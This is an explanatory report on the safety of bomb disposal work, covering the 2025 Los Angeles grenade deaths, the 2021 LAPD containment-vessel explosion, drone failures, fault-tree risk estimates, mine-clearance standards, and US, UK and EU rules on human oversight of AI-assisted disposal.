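On 17 July 2025, the bomb squad of the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department collected two grenades from the garage of a Santa Monica apartment block. The next day, one exploded in the car park of a training centre and killed three of the squad's detectives. The sheriff said the detectives had X-rayed the grenades and believed they were inert, according to Associated Press' *State finds explosion that killed LA County deputies involved serious safety violations* (2026). The detectives had still taken the grenades to the centre to destroy them, Fox News reported.

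California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, issued eight citations. It found that the department had failed to provide effective training, had left explosives unattended and had not assessed the hazards of moving and storing them. The fines came to more than $350,000, including $250,000 for failing to ensure that staff wore suitable protective equipment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Grenade deaths of L.A. County deputies involved 'willful' safety violations, state finds* (2026). The department has appealed.

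These findings describe working practices and do not explain what set off the grenade. The Los Angeles Times' *After grenade kills 3 L.A. sheriff's detectives, D.A. considers charges* (2026) reports that the federal Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) had finished its own investigation by May 2026 but had not published it. Accounts of the last moments differ slightly. ABC7's *Widow files lawsuit over 2025 LA County deputy explosion death* (2026) reports that the grenade exploded while the detectives were transporting it, while the Associated Press reports that it exploded after it reached the centre.

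The widow of one detective, Victor Lemus, alleges that his colleagues used an older X-ray machine and drove to the call without the squad's better-equipped bomb truck. She also says he did not expect a live device at the centre. No court has ruled on these claims. If the last claim is true, Lemus had no reason to protect himself, because he had been told someone else's conclusion as if it were fact.

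Wrongly judging a device inert is dangerous because it weakens several safeguards at once. People who believe a grenade can't explode have less reason to wear a protective suit, use a strong container or keep colleagues away. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Software that wrongly labelled an X-ray image "inert" could cause the same failure, perhaps more easily if the label came with a high confidence score. A squad can limit the damage by following the rules for live devices until it has destroyed the object, whatever the X-ray appears to show.

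CBS News' *Grenade missing in wake of explosion that killed 3 L.A. deputies* reported a week after the explosion that the second grenade was missing. Federal investigators were still interviewing sheriff's executives about it in August 2026, according to unnamed sources in The Current Report's *ATF Continues Investigation into Missing Grenade* (2026). If the missing grenade is live, it could still injure whoever finds it.

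### An overloaded containment vessel

Far more is publicly known about a June 2021 explosion involving a different force, the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD). Its bomb squad had found about 14.5 tonnes of illegal fireworks and more than 300 homemade explosive devices at a house on 27th Street. The squad trucked the commercial fireworks away but considered the leaking homemade devices too dangerous to move or store. It put them in a containment vessel, a truck-mounted steel chamber that can absorb a limited explosion, and set them off in the street.

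The vessel burst, and its roughly 240 kg door flew some 400 m and hit a roof. The explosion sent ten police and federal staff and six civilians to hospital and displaced 75 people, according to the Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General in *Inquiry Regarding the 27th Street Explosion* (2022). Federal investigators classified the explosion as accidental in ATF's *716 E. 27th Street Explosion*.

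The technicians had made two separate errors, one about the load and one about the vessel's limit:

| Quantity | Pounds, as TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| Load, as the technicians estimated it | 16.5 |
| Vessel's limit for repeated use | 19.2 |
| Vessel's limit for a single explosion | 33.3 |
| Load, as ATF calculated it afterwards | at least 39.85 |
| Limit the technicians believed in | 40 |

Correcting only one error might not have prevented the accident. Even if the team had known the lowest true limit, it would have thought the load acceptable at the estimated 16.5 pounds. If it had weighed everything but still believed the limit was 40 pounds, the load would have been just under that limit. But a result that close would probably have made someone check the manual, so weighing was the more useful of the two missing steps.

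The squad had a scale on its truck, but nobody weighed the devices. An officer did use it to weigh the main explosive that the squad added to set the devices off, and the strength of that explosive alone came out almost 77% above the estimate for the whole added charge. The supervisor's total did not include that measurement. Earlier loads for the vessel had been small, so the squad had never weighed them, and the vessel's 36 logged detonations were no evidence that it could take a large load.

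The supervisor's most senior explosives expert on the scene objected several times that there was too much material for one explosion. He said colleagues told him they had done the calculations and he should relax. The supervisor told ATF that he had let the technicians discuss it among themselves so they could speak freely, and that nobody raised the concern with him again. The Inspector General found that he should have supervised more actively. The technicians had started work early that morning, and one had been on duty for more than 14 hours when the vessel burst.

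LAPD's *Update On Explosion Involving Illegal Fireworks on 27th Street* (2021) correctly attributes the explosion to human error, namely estimating the weight by eye, but this explanation is incomplete. The Inspector General's account also includes the mistaken limit, the dismissed objection and the lack of any rule requiring a scale, which fits Smith's finding about failures at higher levels.

The squad's remote tools worked but did not help. The squad X-rayed two of the devices and opened them with a remote cutter, but the supervisor said this was to collect evidence for a prosecution, not to measure the contents. An AI system given the same estimate and the same mistaken limit would also have approved the load.

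LAPD's remedies include written calculations that a supervisor has to verify. Verification works only if the supervisor checks where the numbers came from, because checking the arithmetic alone would have caught neither error. The Inspector General also asked for a scale on every technician's truck and a chance for technicians to voice disagreement in the field.

Police also had not fully cleared the area. Residents of the houses on both sides declined to leave, and police did not count those who stayed. The technician who had objected to the load also noticed reporters and onlookers close to the vessel and had the team pause. Police moved the perimeter out by about a block, which may well have prevented more injuries.

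### Drones that crash or lose contact

A Norwegian coast guard crew had flown a drone from a docked ship eight times without trouble. On the next flight, in March 2026, it accelerated over the dock, stopped responding to the pilot and crashed into a building. The Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority's *Report on military aviation incident involving a Skyranger drone* (2026) attributes the crash to the combined effects of the surroundings and finds that nobody had tested the drone enough to reveal the weakness. By the formula used earlier for planted targets, eight successful flights in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to 31%, and they are even weaker evidence of how the drone will perform in a place where it has not flown before.

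The Authority wants buyers to test drones under operational conditions instead of relying on declarations that the aircraft meet requirements. For a bomb squad, that would mean flying between buildings, near steel structures and close to its own radio equipment.

A drone can lose its link without having an accident if its preset response suits the place. CHIRP's *AAIB-27040 accident report extract*, which relays the official investigation, describes a police drone that strong wind carried out of sight over the English town of Poole. The crew lost contact with it. One of its two batteries had disconnected shortly after take-off, which reduced its top speed. When the other ran low, the drone began to land automatically and hit the wall of a house. Landing was a sensible response to a low battery, but the drone had no safe place to land.

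Another British police drone lost its link in mist at night, and someone found it the next day in a playground miles away, DroneDJ reports. In South Africa, a drone disconnected about 560 m from its take-off point and never returned, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Incident ARACE SIRIN ZT-WYX, Wednesday 5 January 2022*. Sentries who expect a lost drone to return to its take-off point may therefore be watching the wrong area.

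The cause of a satellite navigation failure can be harder to diagnose. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) lost a large, long-range drone in Ukraine after circling it to try to regain a GPS signal. Two attempts at an emergency landing failed. OSCE's *Spot Report 2/2021* (2021) said it was too early to name a cause, so the loss can't be attributed to jamming on this evidence.

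The accident most like a bomb inspection happened at a South African coal mine. A pilot saw an unusual heat source on the drone's infrared camera and descended for a closer look. The drone spiralled down, disconnected and crashed, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident DJI Matrice 200 ZT-WAX, Friday 21 January 2022*. The pilot walked over and collected the pieces. If the heat source had been an IED, the wreck would have been beside it, possibly hiding it, and the team would have had no safe way to retrieve the parts.

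A crashed drone is also a hazard, because damaged lithium batteries can catch fire or explode. Edinburgh Napier University tells its drone crews to clear a 30 m radius around a burning aircraft. That distance accounts only for the battery. The disposal team's existing cordon would normally cover it, but a battery fire could heat the explosive device.

A drone that works perfectly can still be lost if it flies too close to an explosion. One filming a blast at a South African mine disappeared, probably under the debris. The country's aviation authority then advised operators to set safe horizontal and vertical distances in advance, according to DroneXL (2022). A disposal team that wants its drone to inspect the result of a detonation should keep it well back until the detonation is over.

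Only the Norwegian report counts flights that ended safely, and eight are too few to calculate a useful failure rate. A squad can still use the reports to find questions for its own tests, such as where the drone goes when the link fails halfway up a stairwell.

### A fault tree with assumed numbers

A fault tree is a diagram that starts with the harm and branches into the failures that could cause it. Branches meet at an AND gate if the failures must all occur, and at an OR gate if any one is enough. In the 27th Street accident, the mistaken weight and the mistaken limit would meet at an OR gate, because either error alone could have led the squad to accept the load.

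If the failures are independent, the probabilities at an AND gate multiply. At an OR gate they roughly add up, as long as they are small. In the simplest tree for a disposal task, an injury requires both an explosion and a person within range:

chance of injury = chance of explosion × chance that someone is in range when it happens

The following numbers are assumptions chosen to show the method, and they treat anyone within range as injured:

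| Method | Chance of explosion | Chance someone is in range | Chance of injury | Injuries in 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 0.5% | 100% | 0.5% | 50 |
| Drone, well-kept cordon | 2% | 1% | 0.02% | 2 |
| Drone, poorly kept cordon | 2% | 25% | 0.5% | 50 |

The drone sets off four times as many explosions as manual work but, with a good cordon, injures people in only one twenty-fifth as many tasks. It loses that advantage if people are within range 25% of the time. This break-even point is the chance of an explosion in manual work divided by the chance with the drone, so a drone that caused an explosion in 1% of tasks would break even at 50%. The risk of injury is the drone's chance of causing an explosion multiplied by the chance that people are within range, so halving either one halves the risk. Improving the cordon may well be cheaper than improving the drone.

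A larger tree shows where the 2% and the 1% come from. Suppose a crash or unintended contact causes an explosion in 1% of tasks, and a tool acting at the wrong moment causes one in another 1%. An OR gate adds these to about 2%. Suppose also that someone stays in or enters the cordon in 5% of tasks, and that the sentries overlook them in 20% of those cases. An AND gate multiplies these to give 5% × 20% = 1%.

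This calculation fails if the same event causes both failures. Imagine that the team watches the cordon only through the drone's camera. When the drone crashes, the team loses its view at the same moment, so anyone in the cordon goes unnoticed. For explosions caused by a crash, the chance that someone is in range rises from 1% to 5%:

(1% × 5%) + (1% × 1%) = 0.06%

The risk triples even though no single part has become less reliable. A separate camera, or a few sentries who can see the street, would remove most of the added risk.

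The simple tree also leaves out what happens when the drone cannot finish the job. If it fails harmlessly in 10% of tasks and a technician then goes in by hand, this adds 10% × 0.5% = 0.05% to the risk. The total becomes about 0.07%, a seventh of the original risk, and most of it comes from the remaining manual work. Under these assumptions, a squad would reduce risk more by making the drone finish more tasks than by making it less likely to set off a device.

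### When risk moves instead of disappearing

The table counts injuries but does not show who is injured. Manual work endangers a trained technician who has accepted the job and usually wears a protective suit, whereas the drone may endanger a neighbour who stayed at home. The drone would also cause 200 explosions in 10,000 tasks instead of 50, damaging more buildings. Residents might reasonably object to that even if nobody got hurt.

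Teams may also make more attempts because each one seems safe. An operator who would walk up to a device once might send a drone to nudge, lift or shoot at it many times. If each drone attempt carries a 0.02% risk of injury, 25 attempts carry about the same risk as one manual approach, and they would also have a roughly 40% chance of causing an explosion. This argument is based on incentives rather than a count of what squads do. A team could guard against repeated attempts by deciding before the first flight how many to allow.

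In mine clearance, much of the danger comes after detection. The Database of Demining Accidents' *Detection accidents* reports that under 3% of recorded accidents happened while the victim was carrying out a formal detection procedure. The same database's *DDAS records by primary activity* shows that almost two-thirds of accidents between 2005 and 2010 happened during excavation, usually after a metal detector signalled a target. A drone that only searches therefore removes little of the danger to deminers directly. It can still help by reducing the ground they have to work through, but every false alarm that sends someone to dig adds some risk.

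When people wrongly believe that land is clear, the danger shifts from deminers to those who use the land afterwards, and sometimes back to deminers. The Database of Demining Accidents' *Missed-mine accident/incident* covers accidents on ground that a team had already searched and supposedly cleared. Its list of causes includes deminers' errors and management failings such as unsuitable equipment and poor training. Such accidents had become much rarer by 2005–2010, most likely because of better metal detectors, so improved detection can reduce this danger.

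But people change their behaviour when they believe land is safe. In the earlier example of a field with 20 munitions, a drone search with 90% recall cut the risk in each unflagged square to about a tenth. If a family had crossed that ground once a month and then began to work there every day, it would go there about 30 times as often, and its total risk would be roughly three times what it was before the search. A survey map can reduce this danger if it uses different markings for ground searched only by camera and ground cleared by deminers, and if the family sees the map.

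## What rules and standards require of the human operator

Each country decides whether its survey maps must distinguish land searched by camera from land cleared by deminers. Most mine-affected countries have a national authority that sets the rules for clearance organisations, usually by adapting the International Mine Action Standards (IMAS). According to GICHD's *International Mine Action Standards*, a review board drawn from UN agencies, donors and the mine-action community debates and agrees on the technical content of IMAS. The standards generally bind an organisation only when a country adopts them or a contract refers to them.

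### Whether an AI search counts as clearance

In January 2026, IMAS 07.11, the standard on land release, had its first major revision since 2008. *Land Release Research Agenda* (Rabie and Basto, 2026) describes land release as making all reasonable effort to "identify, define, and remove all presence or suspicion of explosive ordnance". The national authority defines "reasonable", and *Technical Note 07.11/03* (United Nations Mine Action Service, 2021) advises it on how to do so.

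Rabie and Basto define clearance as the systematic detection, removal or disposal of explosives according to set criteria, which normally include a depth. An AI search of drone pictures is not clearance, because a camera cannot remove explosives or show what is below the surface.

But an authority can also release land on survey evidence alone, and the 2026 revision opens this route further to drones. According to UNMAS's *29th International Meeting of Mine Action National Directors and United Nations Advisers* (2026), under the new text remote sensing can serve as a technical survey "when properly trialed". The text also replaces the terms "technical" and "non-technical" with "intrusive" and "non-intrusive". Angela De Santis, who helped draft the revision, said that authorities now release land because the evidence meets national criteria, whichever activity produced it.

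In the earlier example of a 10-hectare field with mines along one edge, an authority could therefore use the drone survey to help justify releasing the other 8 hectares. The family would get that land back without anyone having searched the soil, so the strength of the evidence matters more to them than whether the authority records the land as "cleared" or "cancelled".

People in mine action disagree about how far to rely on drone surveys. James Cowan, HALO's chief executive, called the new standard "a permission structure" for cancelling land that doesn't need clearing. HALO's workforce has fallen from about 11,500 to 7,500 in under 18 months, so it has a strong reason to avoid digging where there are no mines. Rabie Al Jawashi, whose Libyan organisation first tried drones in 2016, said it was still unresolved whether a drone survey is enough on its own. His caution fits the evidence better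 where plants or soil could hide a mine.

The type of sensor may also matter. Rabie and Basto describe intrusive methods as ones that disturb or examine the subsurface. A drone with radar or a magnetometer fits that description more easily than one with a colour camera, even though neither touches the ground.

### Approving the method and checking the work

Before work starts, the national authority accredits the organisation and its methods. It then monitors the work (quality assurance) and may inspect a sample of the finished land (quality control). Bonnet's (2018) overview in *Land Release* assigns these steps to IMAS 07.30, 07.40 and 09.20.

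Accreditation is the weakest step for AI. Rabie and Basto report that the lack of commonly accepted protocols for testing remote sensors makes it hard for authorities to authorise them. "Properly trialed" therefore has no agreed meaning. An authority could ask for a seeded trial on local terrain, with separate results for each type of munition, but proving a detection rate near the old 99.6% benchmark would take hundreds of targets. The authority would also have to decide whether a retrained detector needs a new trial.

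A Ukrainian national standard adopted in 2024 recognises drone and satellite images as part of land release, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *State standardization now recognizes the use of UAV and satellite imagery*. Another, in force since May 2025, sets training and certification requirements for people who operate demining machines and covers safety under remote and autonomous control, according to the ministry's *Ukraine officially introduces the specialty of UAV operators*.

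International standards are clearer about the skills of disposal staff than about those of people who review what the AI flags. *New Conventional EOD and IEDD Competency Standards for Mine Action* (Evans and Perkins, 2022) describes separate competency standards for conventional munitions and IEDs. Under IMAS 06.10, organisations should formally assess and document training, according to *IMAS* (2023), an overview of new and amended standards. Al Jawashi listed minimum training for drone surveys among the questions still open.

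### Who answers for a missed mine

Suppose an authority releases a field partly because of an AI search, and a farmer later steps on a mine there. The treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions oblige states to clear their land but don't settle liability. GICHD's *Integrating Liability into Land Release Frameworks* compares the rules in four countries:

| Country | Position of the clearance organisation after an accident |
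|---|---|
| Jordan | Liability passes to the government once it formally accepts the land |
| Laos | If an investigation finds that the work fell short of the standard, the organisation may have to clear the land again; national law decides any compensation |
| Lebanon | No liability if the organisation made all reasonable effort; liability if an independent investigation finds misconduct or a failure to follow the process |
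| Mozambique | The organisation stays responsible for its work, subject to national law and its contracts |

Under the IMAS, the state keeps overall responsibility for victims in every case. Jordan's rule gives organisations certainty, but it makes the government's check at handover more important, because the organisation has less to lose afterwards. Mozambique's rule keeps pressure on the organisation and may make it reluctant to release land that is probably safe.

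Lebanon's approach would suit AI searches best if the authority had defined what a reasonable AI search involves. Without that definition, an organisation could follow its documented procedures while using a detector that misses a third of the mines. To defend a decision to release land, the organisation would need to keep the original images, the software version, the detection threshold and the analyst's reasons for dismissing flags. GICHD calls for clear records of every release decision, and its liability chart lists suppliers of equipment and mapping services among the parties that may share liability. A software company could therefore become party to a claim, depending on its contract and national law.

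### The US directive covers weapons, not all military AI

The main US policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense updated in 2023. It defines a weapon as autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the update removed the word "human" before "operator", though the directive still defines an operator as a person.

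The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons, but it doesn't require a person to approve every shot. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, calls the supposed requirement for a human in the loop a myth. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* adds that "appropriate" has no agreed definition and depends on the weapon, the surroundings and the time available.

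A camera drone that searches for mines is outside the directive because the Department of Defense's text excludes "unarmed platforms", however autonomous they are. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) also lists mines, unexploded ordnance and systems not considered weapon systems as exclusions. The exclusion for unexploded ordnance applies to the munition and does not obviously cover a machine sent to destroy it.

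A drone carrying a disruptor is harder to classify. The disruptor fires a projectile that could kill someone, so calling the drone unarmed would be questionable. But its purpose is to make a bomb safe, so the department could reasonably exclude it as a tool rather than a weapon system. There appears to be no public ruling on the question.

Whether the drone counts as a weapon hardly matters as long as a technician aims and fires the disruptor. Even if it counted as one, it would be at most semi-autonomous, because a person would have selected the target, and weapons limited to that mode normally need no senior review. If software chose the device and fired the disruptor by itself, a drone classed as a weapon would be autonomous and would probably need senior review before development and again before use. The directive waives that review for some non-lethal systems used against objects, but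 only if their force is also non-kinetic, and a disruptor's force is kinetic. The directive would not apply to the same drone if it were classed as a tool.

The directive may soon change. Weaver (2026), in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*, reported the president's order in June, and Just Security says the order gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. Adevărul, relaying the Washington Post, reported in *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome* that officials were still revising it after UN talks in early September. A draft agreement on autonomous weapons had required a person to verify targets identified by AI, but negotiators at those talks removed the requirement under pressure from the United States and Russia.

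Unarmed detection software instead comes under the Pentagon's broader guidance on responsible AI, a 2021 memo that is not binding on its staff. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the guidance, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Some projects were at an early stage, and ten is a small sample. Still, a mine detector needs monitoring after deployment because its performance can drop on new ground.

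### Britain's rules follow the AI

The British defence ministry's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024), applies to AI across defence, whether or not the machine is armed. It would therefore cover both the mine-detection software in the 2026 Essex trial and any drone that used AI to aim a disruptor.

JSP 936 puts into practice the ministry's 2022 ethical principles, one of which begins "Human responsibility for AI-enabled systems must be clearly established". The ministry's organisations must name senior officers responsible for AI, and project teams must assess the risks and review them throughout a system's life. JSP 936 is internal policy, so an injured civilian could not sue simply because it was breached. It also leaves each project to decide what detection rate is acceptable.

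For a disposal team, the British approach is more useful than the US directive. If an unarmed drone misses a mine, the mine can kill a soldier, and the directive does not cover that risk.

### The EU AI Act and police bomb disposal

The European Union's AI Act does not apply to systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". If a police squad borrows an army drone for ordinary law enforcement, that use falls within the Act.

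The EU AI Act's strictest duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Their makers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively, understand their limits, override their output and stop them. The Act specifically mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and generally keep the automatic logs for at least six months.

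Amendments that entered into force in July 2026 postponed these duties, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, including several in law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

Software that recognises bombs may not have to meet the requirements for high-risk systems. The police uses listed as high-risk mostly concern judgments about people, such as whether someone is likely to offend, and about the reliability of evidence. They do not include deciding whether a bag contains an IED. The software could still count as high-risk if it were a safety component of a product that needs outside assessment, but this would depend on the drone's design and on exemptions for police equipment.

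When police use AI to identify a person from a distance by their face, the Act generally requires two people to confirm the match before anyone acts on it, but it contains no comparable rule for cutting a wire on a bomb.

### Permission to fly

Flight rules protect people under the drone, whatever software it runs. In the EU's "open" category, which needs no prior authorisation, the pilot must keep the drone in sight and may not fly over crowds, carry dangerous goods or drop anything. A private company would need specific authorisation, based on a risk assessment, to fly a disposal tool to a device outdoors. The EU rules do not cover flights inside buildings. Police flights are generally outside the EU's common drone rules, so national law governs what a bomb squad may do.

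In the United States, ordinary small-drone rules also require the pilot to keep the aircraft in sight and restrict flights over people. Police can apply for exceptions or fly under separate arrangements for public agencies. A 2018 federal law prohibits flying a drone equipped with a dangerous weapon without the aviation regulator's authorisation, and its definition of such weapons includes devices readily capable of killing someone. A disruptor may meet that definition, so a police squad would be wise to get authorisation before fitting one to a drone, even if it regards the disruptor as a tool.

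UN missions have their own aviation oversight. The United Nations' *Rules and Regulations for Unmanned Aircraft Systems* treats every drone as an aircraft, so even a small camera drone has to meet the organisation's aviation safety standards.

### When a disposal robot becomes a weapon

In July 2016 a gunman killed five police officers in Dallas, Texas, then took cover in a college building. After hours of failed negotiations, police drove a bomb-disposal robot carrying an explosive charge close to him and detonated the charge, killing him. News outlets widely reported it as the first time US police had used a robot to kill someone. A grand jury later declined to charge the officers involved.

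People steered the robot, chose the target and set off the charge, so a ban on autonomous weapons would have made no difference. The robot did not need a special weapon, since disposal robots already carry charges to suspicious objects. A drone that can deliver a charge or fire a disruptor could be used against a person in the same way.

In 2022, San Francisco debated a police proposal to let robots use deadly force when lives were at imminent risk and no other option was as good. California law requires police to get approval from elected local officials to use certain equipment, including drones and ground robots. The department said it had no plans to fit guns to its robots but might use them to deliver explosives in extreme cases.

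Supporters argued that a robot could stop a mass shooting without sending officers into gunfire. Opponents feared that police would kill more readily if they could do it from a distance. An officer near a gunman may shoot in self-defence, but a robot's operator is usually out of danger and must justify force by the risk to other people. Much of the dispute over Dallas is about whether the gunman still posed an immediate risk to others after police had surrounded him.

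The city's Board of Supervisors approved the policy by eight votes to three on 29 November. A week later, after protests, it reversed course, banned the lethal use of robots for the time being and sent the question back to a committee. Police could still use robots for bomb disposal and reconnaissance.

The reversal shows that local approval can separate a machine's use against explosives from its use against people, if the policy names the permitted targets as well as the equipment. A city that simply approved "drones with disruptors" would leave open whether police could fire a disruptor at a person. The city could instead permit these drones only against suspected explosive devices and require a separate decision by a senior officer each time a crew fits a charge.

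### A drone asks to cut a wire

Suppose a police drone in an EU city films a package at a tram stop. Its software identifies it as an IED, proposes cutting one wire and asks the operator to approve. No drone is publicly known to have done this, but the rules can still be applied to this example.

The police would need a qualified bomb technician and a pilot trained under national rules. One person could hold both qualifications, though flying and assessing the device at the same time would be demanding. If the software is not high-risk under the AI Act, the Act's specific requirement for competent, trained overseers does not apply. A technician could then be qualified in bomb disposal without having practised rejecting a bad recommendation from this software. The police force would have to add that training itself.

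The technician in charge of the disposal task should make the decision, because the pilot may know nothing about the wire. For a police drone, none of the rules above explicitly assigns the decision to the technician or sets the minimum information the technician must have before approving. An approval button formally satisfies a requirement for human approval, but the experiments on operators suggest that whether it works depends on how much time and information they have. The force's procedure could require the technician to assess the device before seeing the software's proposal, and a second person to confirm that the cordon is empty.

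The record should contain enough to reconstruct the decision: the video as the operator saw it, the software version, the proposed cut and its confidence score, any alternatives the technician considered, and the times of the approval and the cut. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs would be too short even if it applied. Federal investigators took up to ten months to finish their inquiry into the 2025 grenade explosion in Los Angeles, and lawsuits can start even later.

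If the device explodes and injures a resident, the police authority would usually face a claim first, under national law on public liability. The technician could face discipline or prosecution for serious negligence. The employer may be at fault for poor training or an unsafe procedure, as California's safety agency found in the Los Angeles case.

The drone's manufacturer or the software company might also have to pay compensation. A new EU directive on product liability explicitly covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and may presume a defect if the company refuses.

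The company would probably argue that the technician made the final decision. The technician could reply that the software misidentified the wire and that the display didn't indicate any uncertainty. Both could be right, and a court might divide responsibility between them. If the police recorded only that someone pressed "approve", the court may be unable to tell which mistake caused the explosion.
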